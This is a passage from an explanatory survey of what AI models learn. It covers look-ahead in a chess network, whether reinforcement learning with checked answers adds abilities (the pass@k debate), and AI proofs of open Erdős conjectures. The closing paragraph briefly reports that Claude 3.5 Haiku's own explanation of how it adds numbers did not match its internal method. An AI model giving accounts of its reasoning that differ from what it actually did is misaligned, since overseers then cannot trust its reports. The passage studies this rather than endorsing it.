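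Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied an earlier version of the network on tactical puzzles that are hard to solve without considering future moves. They replaced the network's activity at one square at a time with its activity from an altered position. The replacement had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move when the square was one that a piece would reach later in the best line. Blocking a single attention connection between relevant squares also greatly reduced the odds of the correct move.

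These interventions are good evidence that the network uses information about future moves. But the researchers couldn't explain exactly how it looks ahead, and they tested only one line of play in each position. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found that the network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines of play, though how much it did so varied greatly between positions.

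Knowing that the network looks ahead isn't enough to predict its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated Jenner's tests on puzzles where the correct move seems to emerge in the middle layers, but another move replaces it by the final layer. It concludes that learned preferences about moves override the look-ahead. Someone who knew only about the look-ahead circuit would have expected the network to solve these puzzles.

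### Language models that learn from checked answers

Language models can also learn from the results of their own attempts. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model already trained on text writes solutions to problems, usually in mathematics or programming. A checking program gives each solution a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training makes the rewarded solutions more likely. Each reward carries at most one bit of information, so a million rewards supply at most 125 kilobytes. As with AlphaZero, this need not limit how much useful structure the model gains from producing the solutions.

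Researchers disagree over whether this training adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. They often measure this with pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models' results on several mathematics tests before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with few attempts per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the original models caught up and then overtook them.

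A made-up example with two problems shows how this can happen. Suppose the original model solves the first problem in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%, while the trained model solves the first in 90% and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate is 16% for the original model and 45% for the trained one. With 200 attempts per problem, the average chance of solving a problem at least once is 99% for the original model and 50% for the trained one. Training made the model more reliable but narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

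*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) cites other studies in which pass@*k* rose substantially after training. It argues that reinforcement learning makes the model better at small steps it can already do, and that this produces long solutions that were absent before. For instance, if a problem takes 30 independent steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it solves the whole problem about once in a billion attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, it solves the problem 21% of the time.

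Whether that counts as a new ability depends on the definition. A language model normally gives at least a tiny probability to every possible text, so no solution is strictly absent. Sharpening thirty old skills can still let a model solve a problem that the original model would practically never have solved. Both sides' results could be right for different tasks. Large values of *k* also give a model many chances to guess a final answer, and a checker that looks only at the answer accepts a correct guess as if it were a valid solution.

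*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports attention heads that emerge during this later stage of training, which suggests a change in the algorithm. But it also cites evidence that reinforcement mainly activates or rearranges abilities the model already had. The new heads might do this by connecting existing circuits in a new way.

### Solutions to open problems

If a model solves a problem that nobody has solved before, it can't have got the complete solution from its training data. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had found a counterexample to a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. But companies rarely disclose how many attempts such a result took or how much people helped.

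Adamczewski and Bloom therefore ran a controlled test for the research organisation Epoch AI (*FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). They chose 68 conjectures that Erdős had posed or popularised and that were still open as of August 2026. Models had to prove or disprove them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Each of five models got one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none. With further attempts and larger budgets, Astra solved five in total, at a computing cost of more than $220,000, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

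The number of solved conjectures had grown to 17 by 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the web page for the test. That count included solutions from outside Epoch. Many came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. None of the models Epoch had tested had a published training cutoff later than June, and all of these solutions came after June.

Astra must have had some way of choosing promising steps, because the results rule out both a lookup of finished proofs and a blind search. A short program could in principle find every one of these proofs by generating all possible texts and running each through Lean. But a proof of 1,000 characters, with 100 possible symbols for each, would be one of 10²⁰⁰⁰ texts, which is too many to check.

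It is harder to judge how new those steps were. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that solutions to open problems often combine known ideas, and that even a famous problem may need only a small change to an existing method. Astra's proof of the 1962 Erdős–Sós conjecture is surprisingly short. It counts certain orderings of the points in a graph in two ways and compares the totals. This is a standard technique, though the way Astra applied it may be original.

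Repeated attempts at the same problem provide a little more evidence about how Astra produces proofs. One conjecture was about how many different primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set of *n* whole numbers. Erdős and Paul Turán had shown that this number grows at least as fast as log *n*. Astra proved a stronger result in all four attempts, using what appear to be three distinct arguments, which gave growth rates of at least *n*^(1/8), *n*^(1/3) and *n*^(1/2). We would expect less variety if it were reciting a single stored argument. But its two disproofs of another conjecture were essentially the same, and a model could produce varied proofs by combining stored techniques differently.

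Some of the knowledge may not have come from the weights. The models could run programs, use computer algebra and consult 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. Researchers could find out how much Astra relied on the papers by repeating the attempts without them. Epoch has published transcripts of some attempts, with the model's written reasoning and the code it ran. These can show which approaches the model tried, but they may not show how it chose them. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added two numbers didn't match the method researchers found inside it.
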